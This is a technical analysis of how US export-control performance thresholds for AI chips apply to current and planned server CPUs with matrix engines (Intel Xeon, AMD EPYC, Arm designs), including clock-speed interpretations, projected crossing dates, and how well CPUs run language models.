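CSET used the all-core turbo where the maker advertised one and the base clock where it didn't. It ignored overclocking, which means running a chip faster than its maker advertises. This convention is sensible for comparing hundreds of products from their datasheets, but it has two weaknesses. First, a chip can get a much lower TPP just because its maker publishes only a base clock. Second, the method multiplies the 2,048 operations per cycle that a core reaches only in AMX matrix work by an all-core turbo advertised for ordinary code. The core probably can't hold that speed during matrix work.

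The manual supports this objection. A processor may exceed its AMX clock limit when its matrix engines are less than 15 percent busy. But engines that are 15 percent busy at 3.9 GHz do less arithmetic per second than fully busy engines at 1.1 GHz. An engineer calculating the most multiply-accumulates the chip can do per second would therefore use the AMX clock.

The H100 is a useful precedent because Nvidia evidently assumes a slower clock for matrix work than for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The chip has 132 processing blocks that each perform 8,192 matrix operations per cycle at 8-bit precision, so the advertised 1,979 trillion operations per second imply a clock speed of 1.83 GHz. Each block performs 256 ordinary 32-bit operations per cycle, so the advertised rate of about 67 trillion per second implies 1.98 GHz. The H100's usual TPP of 15,832 is based on the slower clock.

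Treating the 6980P in the same way would mean using its all-core turbo frequency under AMX. With the frequency estimated above, its TPP is about 4,474, or 7 percent under the limit. The chip would exceed the limit if the actual frequency were just 0.16 GHz higher than estimated.

There is also a case for using the higher clock speeds. Intel sets the AMX limit to manage power and heat, and an owner with better cooling may be able to raise it. KitGuru notes that the 698X is unlocked, so its owner can change the clock settings. A regulator concerned with what a buyer in China could get out of a chip has little reason to accept a limit that the buyer can raise. The words "theoretically possible" also suggest that BIS didn't want makers to lower their figures by pointing to practical limits.

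The 698X shows how much the choice of clock speed affects TPP. Its 86 cores provide 1,409 TPP per gigahertz, so its TPP is 1,550 at the AMX base clock, 2,818 at the all-core speed for AMX, 4,227 at the all-core speed for ordinary code, and 5,918 at 4.2 GHz, the highest speed it can reach under AMX with few cores busy. If Intel doesn't market the chip for data centres, only the 4,800 threshold applies, and only the 4.2 GHz figure exceeds it.

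The all-core speed under AMX seems the best reading, because it matches how Nvidia rates its own matrix hardware and because the chip can run at that speed. But it isn't the safest reading for an exporter, because a company that used the AMX clock to justify shipping a 6980P to China would be relying on an interpretation that BIS has never endorsed, and CSET's method would put the same chip in the stricter tier.

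A smaller ambiguity is whether vector units count toward a CPU's total. BIS adds up the processing units on a chip, and each core has both a matrix engine and vector units. If BIS counted both, each core would have 18.432 TPP per gigahertz instead of 16.384, and the 6980P would have 4,719 at its base clock and reach 4,800 at 2.03 GHz. But the H100's figure of 15,832 leaves out its ordinary arithmetic units, so counting a CPU's vector units would treat CPUs more strictly than AI chips.

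### How Intel classifies the 6980P

Intel's product page lists the 6980P under 5A992.C, an entry for encryption products. According to Intel's key to its export codes, the C means the chip has US mass-market approval. If Intel believed the chip met the thresholds of either tier of 3A090, the correct paragraph would be 5A992.z.

Intel has therefore either reached a lower figure than the advertised base clock gives or has not applied the thresholds to the chip. Intel knows the true die area and AMX clock speeds. The 6980P would fall outside both tiers if its base clock when running AMX were below 1.74 GHz, or if its die were somewhat larger and the clock were 2.0 GHz. Intel's lawyers may instead have concluded that 3A090 doesn't apply to general-purpose processors. The listing doesn't show which explanation is right, and Intel warns that its classifications are only recommendations, not legal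 advice. The listing is still the most direct evidence of how a CPU maker treats a chip so close to the thresholds.

Intel also publishes a list of "export compliance metrics" for its processors, and it revised the Xeon part in September 2026. The list gives each chip's performance in GFLOPS (billions of floating-point operations per second) and its adjusted peak performance (APP), an older weighted measure for computers, but not its TPP. Intel traces the GFLOPS figure to changes that BIS made to the rules in 2007, long before any Xeon had a matrix engine. To calculate TPP, an exporter has to find the operations per cycle in one Intel document and the clock speed in another, and then decide which clock speed to use.

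### Other CPUs on sale

The table below compares the 6980P with other chips. Intel's *Performance Index* gives the core count of the fifth-generation Xeon, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6+ Clearwater Forest puts 18A in the data center* gives the core count and clock speeds of Intel's 288-core model. Manufacturers advertise the clock speeds of the two older Xeons and all the figures in rows where the last column names only a manufacturer's specifications.

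| Chip | Cores | TPP per GHz | TPP at base clock | TPP at all-core turbo | Source for cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon Platinum 8480+ (4th generation, AMX) | 56 | 918 | 1,835 | 2,753 | Intel |
| Xeon Platinum 8592+ (5th generation, AMX) | 64 | 1,049 | 1,992 | 3,041 | Intel |
| Xeon 6980P (Xeon 6, AMX) | 128 | 2,097 | 4,194 | 6,711 | Supermicro |
| Xeon 6990E+ (vector units only) | 288 | 295 | 649 | 826 | Tom's Hardware |
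| AMD EPYC 9965 (vector units only) | 192 | 393 | 885 | 1,317 | AMD specifications |
| Nvidia Vera (vector units only) | 88 | 270 | not calculated | 1,081 at an assumed 4 GHz | Nvidia |
| Amazon Graviton4 (vector units only) | 96 | 197 | 551 at its only advertised speed | same | Amazon specifications |
| Apple M4 (SME, with GPU and Neural Engine) | 10 | not applicable | not applicable | about 600 for the whole chip | Apple specifications |

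The two older Xeons can't reach a TPP of 4,800 at any clock speed they support, since the 56-core chip would need 5.2 GHz and the 64-core chip 4.6 GHz. Whether they fall into the lighter tier again depends on which clock speed is used. At the base clock, both have a TPP below 2,400, so they would need a performance density of at least 3.2. That would require less than about 620 square millimetres of silicon, and server CPUs of this kind are much bigger. At the all-core turbo, both pass 2,400, and a density of only 1.6 is enough. The 64-core chip has that density if its dies cover 1,900 square millimetres or less. CSET's choice of the all-core turbo can therefore determine whether a Xeon requires a notice to BIS.

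The Xeon 6990E+, which Intel introduced in 2026, has more than twice as many cores as the 6980P but about an eighth of its TPP. Its small, efficient cores have no AMX. According to Tom's Hardware, they also lack AVX-512 and support only the older AVX2 instructions, which work on 256-bit registers. The figure in the table is based on the assumption that each core can do two of these vector operations per cycle, half the throughput of AVX-512. Adding cores brings a CPU near the thresholds only if the cores contain matrix engines.

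AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 server CPU has wider vector units but is also below every threshold in 3A090, whichever clock the exporter uses. Each core handles two 512-bit vector operations per cycle, the same as an Intel core without AMX, so each core has 2.048 TPP per gigahertz. The chip would need to run at 4.07 GHz to reach 1,600, and its maximum boost is 3.7 GHz. If only its vector units counted, the 6980P would also be below every threshold, with a TPP of 839 at its all-core turbo.

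### Vera and other Arm server CPUs

The Arm server CPUs in the table have no separate matrix engine, but their vector units have instructions for multiplying small matrices. One multiplies a 2-by-8 matrix by an 8-by-2 matrix, which takes 32 multiply-accumulates, or 64 operations. Graviton4, which Amazon uses in its own cloud, has four 128-bit vector units per core. If all four execute this instruction in every cycle, the core performs 256 8-bit operations per cycle and has 2.048 TPP per gigahertz, the same as an AVX-512 core.

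Vera, the CPU that Nvidia has offered to Chinese customers, has 88 cores according to Nvidia, and each core has six such vector units. Each core can therefore do at most 384 8-bit operations per cycle, which is 3.072 TPP per gigahertz. The whole chip would need to run at about 5.9 GHz to reach a TPP of 1,600. Nvidia sells Vera in racks of 192 CPUs. At an assumed 4 GHz, a full rack has a TPP of about 208,000, about the same as 13 H100s.

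This makes the simplest explanation for Nvidia's Chinese offer more convincing. If Vera's TPP is around 1,000, Nvidia doesn't need a licence exception or a favourable reading of 3A090. The thresholds are a problem only for CPU makers that put a large matrix engine in every core. Among the established server CPU makers in the table, Intel is the one that does this.

### A client chip with SME

In Apple's M4, each cluster of cores shares one SME unit. A unit with 512-bit vectors that completes one outer product per cycle has 16.384 TPP per gigahertz, the same as an AMX core. The M4 has two clusters, so its SME units contribute at most about 144 TPP at 4.4 GHz. Counting one unit for each of the ten cores would wrongly give 721.

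BIS's formula covers every processing unit on the chip, so the GPU and the Neural Engine, Apple's block for running neural networks, also count. The ten-core GPU performs about 4.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which adds 147 to the total. Apple advertises 38 trillion operations per second for the Neural Engine. If those are 8-bit operations, they add 304, bringing the total to about 595. If they are 16-bit, the total is about 900.

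Either way, the CPU cores account for less of the total than the Neural Engine does. Apple's next generation, the M5, added matrix hardware to the GPU, but even quadrupling the GPU's contribution would bring the M4's total to only about 1,040, or 1,340 with a 16-bit Neural Engine. The threshold for chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres is 4,800, so processors of this size are well below it. In larger client chips, the GPU is likely to reach that threshold long before the CPU cores do.

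## When will ordinary server CPUs pass the thresholds?

Intel's largest server CPU will almost certainly pass a TPP of 4,800 at its advertised base clock in 2027, when Intel plans to double the chip's core count to 256. Intel's mid-range chips will probably enter the lighter tier of 3A090 in 2028. Most new servers are unlikely to pass a threshold that affects them before about 2030. Whether they pass one then depends mainly on how AMD builds the matrix hardware it has planned for 2028.

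These dates assume that BIS does not change its four TPP limits. Three of them, 1,600, 2,400 and 4,800, are the thresholds in 3A090. The fourth, 21,000, is the ceiling in the licensing policy that BIS relaxed in 2026 for some chips bound for China. The table gives the number of cores a CPU needs to reach each limit at 2.5 GHz.

| TPP | Vector units only | One AMX-sized engine per core | An engine twice that size per core |
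|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 313 | 40 | 20 |
| 2,400 | 469 | 59 | 30 |
| 4,800 | 938 | 118 | 59 |
| 21,000 | 4,102 | 513 | 257 |

A clock speed of 2.5 GHz is between Intel's advertised base and all-core turbo speeds for the Xeon 6980P, but it is probably faster than the chip can run with all its matrix engines in use. If an exporter calculates with 2.0 GHz instead, a chip needs a quarter more cores to reach each threshold.

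For large server CPUs, the first threshold that matters in practice is a total processing performance of 2,400. Below that, the controls cover only chips with a performance density of at least 3.2, and these CPUs have too much die area to reach it.

### Growth since 2023

Intel has sold three generations of Xeon with AMX. The figures below are for a top or near-top model from each.

| | Xeon 8480+ | Xeon 8592+ | Xeon 6980P |
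|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | early 2023 | late 2023 | 2024 |
| Cores | 56 | 64 | 128 |
| Base clock (GHz) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 8-bit operations per core per cycle | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| TPP at base clock | 1,835 | 1,992 | 4,194 |

At the base clock, TPP rose by a factor of 2.3, entirely because of the extra cores. The base clock and the work each core does per cycle are the same as in 2023. At the all-core turbo speed, which rose by 7 percent, TPP rose by a factor of 2.4.

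The annual growth rate of TPP depends heavily on the end date. From January 2023 to September 2024, when the 6980P came out, TPP grew by about 64 percent a year. Intel has not released a faster AMX chip since then, so the rate from January 2023 to December 2026 is only 24 percent. If a 256-core chip with the same base clock arrives in late 2027, the rate since 2023 will be about 38 percent.

Three products give only two increases in TPP. The first was 9 percent and the second was more than 100 percent. The second increase came from a change that Intel can't make every two years. In 2024, Intel moved input and output onto separate dies and put up to three dies of cores in one package (Wong and Patel, 2026, *CPUs are Back*).

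Growth in the mid-range was slower. The 8462Y+, a 32-core Xeon from 2023, has a base clock of 2.8 GHz according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Claims Sapphire Rapids up to 7X Faster Than AMD EPYC Genoa*, which gives it a TPP of 1,468. One of today's 48-core Xeons would have a TPP of 1,966 at 2.5 GHz, about a third more. A trend line through so few chips is not very reliable, and the manufacturers' plans are a better guide to the next two or three years.

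### Intel's next two generations

Intel's next server CPU with AMX is Diamond Rapids, which it will sell as Xeon 7. In June 2026, Intel promised 192 cores, 50 percent more than the current generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 ‘Diamond Rapids’ CPUs officially launching in 2027*. In August, Intel (2026) raised the figure to 256 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. In *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome suggests that Intel added the 256-core version very recently to match AMD, and expects the chip in the second half of 2027. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, reported in November that a partner company had a Diamond Rapids server running at a supercomputing conference.

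Intel's announcement gives no clock speed, but the chip would pass 4,800 even at a low one. If every core has today's matrix engine, a 256-core version would reach 4,800 at 1.14 GHz and a 192-core version at 1.53 GHz, compared with 2.29 GHz for the 6980P.

Intel describes the chip's AMX as "enhanced", which could mean more number formats, faster data movement or more arithmetic per cycle. Only more arithmetic per cycle would raise TPP substantially. Wong and Patel report that pairs of cores share a cache in Diamond Rapids. If each pair also shared a matrix engine, the 256-core chip would have 128 engines and the same TPP per gigahertz as the 6980P. AMX has been a per-core feature so far, so sharing engines seems unlikely.

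Intel has announced nothing above 256 cores, but a leaker known as Jaykihn expects a 512-core version a few months after the launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's upcoming Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' server CPUs reportedly delayed to 2027*. The claim deserves some weight because the same leak included the delay to 2027 and the 256 cores before Intel confirmed either.

The successor, Coral Rapids, matters more for ordinary servers because Intel cancelled the cheaper version of Diamond Rapids, which had eight memory channels instead of sixteen. Wong and Patel say this leaves Intel's highest-volume market without a new generation until at least 2028. Killian (2026) reports in *Intel Confirms HyperThreading Returns Starting With Coral Rapids In 2028* that Intel's chief executive has discussed Coral Rapids as a 2028 product. ServeTheHome describes it as an enormous family of chips, so it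 probably includes mid-range models. Because buyers of mid-range Xeons get no new matrix hardware in 2027, Intel's flagship and mid-range chips will cross the thresholds at different times.

### AMD's Venice

AMD's newest server CPU, Venice, has up to 256 cores and a power limit of up to 600 watts. AMD put it into production in July and said servers would be available from the fourth quarter (AMD, 2026). Venice has no matrix engine. AMD has not published the details of the new core, but if its vector units do as much work per cycle as the previous generation's, the 256-core chip has 524 TPP per gigahertz. It would reach 1,600 TPP at 3.05 GHz and 2,400 at 4.58 GHz. Passing 1,600 would have no legal effect, because the chip's eight compute dies and two I/O dies are too large for it to reach a density of 3.2.

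It is unclear whether BIS's formula applies to one new instruction in Venice. Wong and Patel describe it as multiplying 16-by-16 grids of single bits, which is useful for simulating circuits. A 512-bit register holds two such grids, and multiplying two pairs takes 8,192 one-bit multiplications and as many accumulations. If a core could do this every cycle, the formula would give it 16.384 TPP per gigahertz, the same as an AMX core, and Venice would pass 4,800 at 1.14 GHz. AMD would have a good argument that the instruction doesn't count, because it combines its results with the logical operations OR and XOR, whereas the rule's multiply-accumulate is ordinary multiplication and addition. Wong and Patel also consider single bits too imprecise for language models. An exporter would still have to make this case, because the formula sets no minimum bit length.

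### ACE, the shared matrix extension

AMD's Florence, the generation after Venice, is due in 2028, and AMD lists ACE (AI Compute Extensions) among its features. ACE is a set of matrix instructions for x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD processors share. The two companies published the specification through a joint group, and both have committed to support it in future CPUs, according to Overclock3D's *AMD and Intel confirm “ACE” AI Compute Extensions for x86*. Most of the specification's authors work for AMD, according to HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions*, and Intel has given no clear date for its own support.

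Like Arm's SME, ACE uses outer products. One instruction multiplies two 512-bit vector registers of 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a 16-by-16 grid, performing 1,024 multiply-accumulates. An equivalent vector instruction performs 64, which is the basis of the sixteenfold gain reported in TweakTown's *AMD and Intel Unveil ACE*. TPP could rise at most eightfold for an AMD core, because the core already completes two vector instructions per cycle.

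The gain could also be zero. xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) explains that the specification doesn't set how many cycles the instruction must take. A designer could build enough multipliers to fill the whole grid in one cycle, which would give each core 16.384 TPP per gigahertz, the same as AMX. Or the designer could use the core's existing vector multipliers to fill one row per cycle, so that the instruction takes 16 cycles. That core would run the same software, but its TPP per gigahertz would stay at about 2.

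xpu.pub expects designers to choose something close to the cheap version. An AMX engine takes up 12 percent of the area of an Intel core, a quarter of it for the tile registers and the rest for multipliers. ACE should add only about 3 percent, which is roughly the cost of the registers alone. xpu.pub also argues that a large array of multipliers would be wasted, because a program has to move the results out of the grid one row at a time.

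That argument is weaker for large matrices, because a program doesn't need to empty the grid after every instruction. If the matrices are 4,096 numbers deep, it can add 1,024 products to the same grid before it reads out the 16 rows, so moving the results takes a tiny share of the time. A full array would be useful there as long as the core could supply new inputs fast enough. AMD has also promised a "new Matrix Engine" for this generation of cores, which suggests dedicated hardware rather than a feature that reuses the vector units. Florence will probably get more than the minimum, but AMD hasn't published the figures needed to calculate its TPP.

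### Arm server cores

The Arm server CPUs now coming to market increase throughput by adding cores. Amazon's Graviton5 has 192 cores, twice as many as Graviton4, and Microsoft's Cobalt 200 has 132. Both use Arm's Neoverse V3 core design. If V3's vector units match those of the core in Graviton4, Graviton5 has 393 TPP per gigahertz and would need to run at 4.07 GHz to reach 1,600 TPP. Arm has also begun selling a complete server CPU built from the same cores, with Meta as the first customer.

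Fujitsu plans to release MONAKA, an Arm server CPU with 144 cores, in 2027. The company has described it as using Arm's vector instructions, and at Graviton4's rate per core it would have a TPP of about 737 at 2.5 GHz. Fujitsu is also designing a successor, MONAKA-X, for a Japanese supercomputer planned for around 2030. SME would suit MONAKA-X better, since supercomputer users write a lot of matrix code. A chip with 144 cores and one 512-bit SME unit in each would have a TPP of 5,898.

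A successor to Nvidia's Vera with the same six vector units per core would need 174 cores at 3 GHz to reach the 1,600 threshold, about twice as many as Vera has. Nvidia could add SME, but it has less reason to than any other CPU maker because it sells Vera alongside GPUs that do the same arithmetic far faster.

Even if SME spreads to Arm servers, TPP need not rise as much as it would with ACE. xpu.pub prefers the shared matrix units of Arm and IBM because programs seldom use matrix units on every core at once. A 192-core chip at 2.5 GHz would have a TPP of 7,864 with a 512-bit unit for each core, but only 1,966 with one for every four cores, which would probably keep it outside both tiers.

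### If Intel only adds cores

If each core keeps today's matrix engine, Diamond Rapids at 2.5 GHz would have a TPP of 192 × 2.5 × 16.384 = 7,864 with 192 cores and 10,486 with 256. The 6980P would also exceed 4,800 at 2.5 GHz, but not at its base clock of 2.0 GHz. Both versions of Diamond Rapids would stay above it even at 2.0 GHz, with 6,291 and 8,389, so the flagship would pass the threshold in 2027 whichever version Intel sells in volume.

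The chip would need 513 cores at 2.5 GHz to reach 21,000. With 512 cores it would fall just short, at 20,972, but a slightly higher clock speed would take it over the threshold. Intel took three years to go from 128 cores to a planned 256, and another doubling at that pace would come around 2030. If the leak is right, a 512-core chip could exist in 2028.

If a mid-range chip has three-eighths as many cores as the flagship, as a 48-core Xeon does next to the 128-core 6980P, a mid-range Coral Rapids in 2028 would have 96 cores and a TPP of 3,932. It would be in the lighter tier if it had less than about 2,460 square millimetres of silicon, which is more than the estimated area of today's flagship. Stacking increases the area that BIS counts, though. In Diamond Rapids, Intel places the cores on top of base dies that hold the cache, and BIS counts both layers if both use non-planar transistors.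 A mid-range chip would need 118 cores to reach a TPP of 4,800, probably in the generation after Coral Rapids.

Mid-range chips could pass the threshold sooner if regulators calculate performance at a higher clock speed. A 48-core Xeon passes 2,400 at 3.05 GHz, so some of today's mid-range chips might already be above that line at their advertised all-core turbo speed. They would then be controlled if their density was at least 1.6.

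Most new servers would stay below the thresholds in this scenario. AMD puts its share of server CPU revenue at 46 percent, Arm chips take some of the rest, and some of the chips Intel sells lack AMX. With vector units alone, a CPU needs 469 cores at 2.5 GHz to reach even 2,400. AMD's largest chip went from 192 cores to 256 in two years. At that rate, it would have about 455 cores in 2030 and 607 in 2032, and AMD's ordinary models would take years longer to reach 469.

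### If each core also does twice the work

A matrix engine twice the size would perform 4,096 operations per cycle and give each core 32.768 TPP per gigahertz. If this is what Intel means by "enhanced", Diamond Rapids at 2.5 GHz would have a TPP of 15,729 with 192 cores, almost the same as an H100, and 20,972 with 256 cores. The 256-core version could then pass the 21,000 threshold in 2027 at any clock speed above about 2.5 GHz, and a larger Coral Rapids would pass it in 2028.

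The larger engine would make more difference for mid-range chips. A 96-core Coral Rapids would have 7,864 instead of 3,932, putting it straight into the strict tier in 2028. Even a 64-core chip would have 5,243. The date for most new servers would hardly change, because Intel's engine doesn't affect AMD, Amazon or Nvidia chips.

### If matrix engines spread

ACE could change where most new servers stand relative to the thresholds within one generation. If Florence has 256 cores, the same as Venice, and AMD gives each one a full array, the TPP of AMD's flagship at 2.5 GHz would rise from 1,311 to 10,486. A 96-core model would go from 492 to 3,932, and a 128-core model, the largest that AMD now offers in its smaller package, would reach 5,243.

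AMD's flagship would therefore pass 4,800 in 2028, but the rest of the range might take longer. xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026) puts Venice's large package in the last quarter of 2026 and the small one in the first half of 2027. If Florence has a similar delay, many of its cheaper chips would arrive in 2029 and take another year or so to replace Venice in new orders. Most new servers could then pass 2,400 around 2030, if a typical chip has at least 59 cores.

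That seems a reasonable guess for the big cloud companies, which buy a large share of all servers. Wong and Patel describe operators replacing ten or more old servers with one new one to free up power for GPUs, which favours chips with many cores. Small businesses buy smaller chips, and a 32-core CPU with a full ACE array has a TPP of 1,573 at 3 GHz, which is below every threshold. A 16-core desktop chip at 5 GHz would have 1,311, far below the 4,800 that applies outside data centres.

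The dates in the table are based on an assumed clock speed of 2.5 GHz for future chips and the base clock for today's 6980P. At 2.5 GHz, the 6980P would already exceed 4,800.

| Scenario | Flagship | Mid-range (96 cores in 2028) | Most new servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cores only | 4,800 in 2027; 21,000 around 2030 | 2,400 in 2028; 4,800 after 2030 | 2,400 in the mid-2030s or later |
| More cores, twice the work per cycle | 4,800 in 2027; 21,000 in 2027 or 2028 | 4,800 in 2028 | 2,400 in the mid-2030s or later |
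| Full-size engines at AMD and Arm too | 4,800 in 2027 (Intel) and 2028 (AMD) | 2,400 in 2028 or 2029; 4,800 after 2030 | 2,400 around 2030; 4,800 some years later |

The 2027 date for Intel's flagship is the most certain, since it depends only on a chip that Intel has already announced and partners have shown running. The dates for most new servers are the least certain because they depend on AMD's choice of hardware and on the core counts of unannounced chips.

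### Power

Power limits how much of its theoretical TPP a chip can sustain. The 6980P has an estimated TPP of 4,474 with all its matrix engines busy, within a 500-watt limit, or about 8.9 per watt. If Intel raised the limit to 600 watts, as AMD has, without improving efficiency, a 256-core chip running at 1.28 GHz could sustain about 5,370, which is above the 4,800 threshold. At 500 watts, an efficiency gain of about 7 percent would be enough to pass it, and Diamond Rapids moves to a newer manufacturing process.

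Power is a much greater obstacle to reaching 21,000. At today's efficiency, a CPU would need about 2,350 watts to sustain that figure. To do so at 600 watts, it would have to be almost four times as efficient. Doubling the size of each engine wouldn't help much if the chip then had to halve its clock speed to stay within its power limit.

This matters only if exporters calculate TPP from the clock speed the chip can hold during matrix work. If they use the advertised all-core turbo for ordinary code, every added multiplier counts in full, including those the chip can't keep running. The gap between a CPU's TPP and its real throughput would then widen as matrix engines grew, and the flagship would reach the 21,000 threshold years before it could do that much arithmetic.

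### Chip area and customers

Matrix engines take up space that could hold more cores. Wong and Patel write that when Intel introduced AMX in 2023, a single large die had room for only 34 cores, down from 40 in the previous generation. By xpu.pub's figure, AMX takes up 12 percent of a core's area, so a chip with 256 AMX cores could fit about 291 without it. Intel has already given up AMX for more cores in its 288-core Xeon 6+. But the earlier chips in that line sold poorly, according to Wong and Patel, so Intel has little reason to drop AMX from its main range.

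Customer demand may matter more. AMD expects annual sales of data-centre CPUs to grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2030, with much of the growth coming from AI agents. These agents need CPUs to compile code, query databases and run the programs that a model writes. The model usually runs on GPUs, so a company buying CPUs for this work would rather have 35 extra cores than a matrix engine in each of the other cores.

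Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* notes some demand for running small models on CPUs, but vector units can already do part of this work. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* says they handle models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In AMD's own test of a 20-billion-parameter model, two Venice chips without matrix engines produced 1,528 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while two Xeon 6980Ps produced 1,114. AMD ran both systems with its own software library, which may not make full use of the Xeons' AMX matrix engines, so the test is weak evidence of which hardware is better.

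It does suggest that AMD can compete for this work without a full matrix array. The version of ACE that takes little die area would let AMD run the same software as Intel and keep most of the die for cores. Florence could then reach 512 cores and still have a TPP of only 2,621 at 2.5 GHz, half that of a 128-core Xeon.

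## Can a CPU above the threshold do the work of an AI chip?

A CPU above the threshold can't replace an AI chip for most AI work, because TPP doesn't account for memory. A CPU with the same TPP as an AI chip could in theory process a prompt about as fast, but it would usually generate the answer several times more slowly. CPUs are still useful for AI, but much of that work needs so little arithmetic that a CPU far below the thresholds would do it just as well.

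### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training. To produce each token, the chip reads every weight from memory and uses it in a single multiply-accumulate. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes and needs 140 billion operations per token.

Intel's Xeon 6980P has twelve memory channels. With modules that make 8,800 million 8-byte transfers a second, its DRAM bandwidth is about 845 gigabytes per second (GB/s), so reading the 70 gigabytes takes 83 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes a quarter of a millisecond at the chip's estimated all-core AMX speed. The matrix engines are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and a single user gets at most 12 tokens a second.

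The chip's vector units alone would need 1.3 milliseconds for the same arithmetic, still far less than 83 milliseconds. Removing the matrix engines would therefore hardly slow the chip when it serves one user at a time, but it would cut the TPP from about 4,474 to 839.

The table gives the same upper limit for other chips. Vera's bandwidth is NVIDIA's published figure. The H20 is a GPU that NVIDIA designed for China after the 2023 rules.

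| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Reads of a 70 GB model per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 69 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia Vera (CPU) | about 1,081 | 1,200 | 17 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P (CPU) | about 4,474 | 845 | 12 |

The H20 has about half the Xeon's TPP but reads the model nearly five times as often. Even Vera, with a quarter of the Xeon's TPP, reads it 40 percent more often than the Xeon does.

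A few CPUs have much more bandwidth because they come with HBM. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives figures of about 500 GB/s for recent CPU servers and up to 7,000 GB/s for Microsoft's HBv5 cloud machines, which combine several AMD CPUs with HBM.

When the model reads a prompt, however, it processes all the tokens together and uses each weight it loads for every token. A 2,000-token prompt needs 280 trillion operations, which take the Xeon half a second and the H200 0.14 seconds at peak rates, so arithmetic is the limit on both chips.

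Serving many users at once has a similar effect, since one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. The Xeon would need a batch of about 330 users before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. This estimate ignores the key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for each conversation, which the chip also has to read for every token. TPP is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can process prompts, serve large batches or train a model, but a poor guide to how fast it can generate text for a handful of users.

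### How much of the peak do CPUs reach?

Even when arithmetic limits their speed, CPUs fall well short of their theoretical peak. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, ran layers of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on a 36-core Xeon with a peak of 73.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second. PyTorch, a standard AI software library, reached 5.4 trillion using Intel's AMX code, or 7 percent of the peak. They raised the rate to 21.3 trillion, or 29 percent, by rearranging the weights to match the AMX tiles and cutting the work into pieces that fit the caches. The peak figure assumes the 2.0 GHz base clock, so these percentages would be lower against a peak calculated at the turbo clock.

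Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIA*, measured 20 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a 2023-generation Xeon and 40 trillion on a Xeon from the generation that includes the 6980P. The higher figure equals 640 in the units used by the controls, below the lowest threshold of 1,600.

*DualPace* (Lin, Wu and Chow, 2026) cites the same team's comparison of the 2023 Xeon with an H100. The Xeon reached 4 to 11 percent of the GPU's speed on work limited by arithmetic and 15 to 35 percent on work limited by memory, where TPP matters least.

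Small batches leave much of AMX's throughput unused. According to *DECA* (2025), a tile multiplication takes 16 cycles regardless of how many of the tile's 16 rows hold data. With one user, only one row holds data, so AMX does a sixteenth of the useful work it could. Chen and colleagues found that the ordinary vector units were faster than AMX when a block of weights was applied to four or fewer tokens, so their software switches between the two.

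Arm's SME runs into the same memory limit. *SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested an Apple M4 Pro, a laptop chip with two SME units. The SME units reached 2.92 trillion 16-bit operations per second, eight ordinary cores reached 1.85 trillion, and the two together reached 4.27 trillion. But the cores could already read memory at 247 GB/s on their own, and adding the SME units didn't raise that. On short questions, the team's software was about as fast as llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on CPUs, with one or two requests at a time, and up to 3.94 times as fast with larger batches.

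The same software reached 72 to 96 percent of the speed of the laptop's GPU, but that GPU performs only about 8 trillion operations per second, less than a hundredth of an H100's 16-bit peak.

Chen and Chen also tested a newer version of the Kunpeng 920, a server CPU from the Chinese company Huawei, with one SME unit per core. Huawei, like Intel, therefore puts matrix engines throughout a server CPU, and US export controls can't keep Huawei's chip out of China.

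### Very large models in CPU memory

CPUs have a clear advantage in memory capacity. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, while a two-socket server can hold more than a terabyte. The extra capacity helps with mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 8 of the 256 selectable experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. A machine has to store all the weights but reads only a small part of them for each token, which suits a CPU's large, slow memory.

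Several research groups have built hybrid systems that keep the experts in CPU memory and run them on the CPU, while a GPU handles the rest of the model. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as V3, at its original 8-bit precision on two 32-core AMD server CPUs and two consumer GPUs. They got 21.5 tokens per second, just above the 20 that they treat as the standard for a cloud service.

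Those AMD CPUs have no matrix engine, and each has a TPP of only about 290, even at its highest clock speed of 4.4 GHz. But together they have 24 memory channels with a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB/s, and the team's code for multiplying the weights reached 947 GB/s. A regulator judging this machine by TPP would have no reason to be interested in it, except perhaps for its GPUs.

However, the system doesn't scale to many users, so it could serve an office but not the public. With six requests at once, total output was only 1.61 times that of a single request, because different requests tend to use different experts and the CPUs have to read more weights.

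The CPUs are also slow to read long prompts. Wang and colleagues estimate that the AMX system of Chen and colleagues would need about 100 seconds to read a 32,000-token prompt, even with the weights compressed to 4 bits. Wang and colleagues instead sent the weights to a GPU piece by piece and computed there, which took less than 30 seconds. A higher TPP would help considerably, since CPUs with four times the matrix throughput could in theory cut the 100 seconds to 25. Intel's planned chips move toward that throughput.

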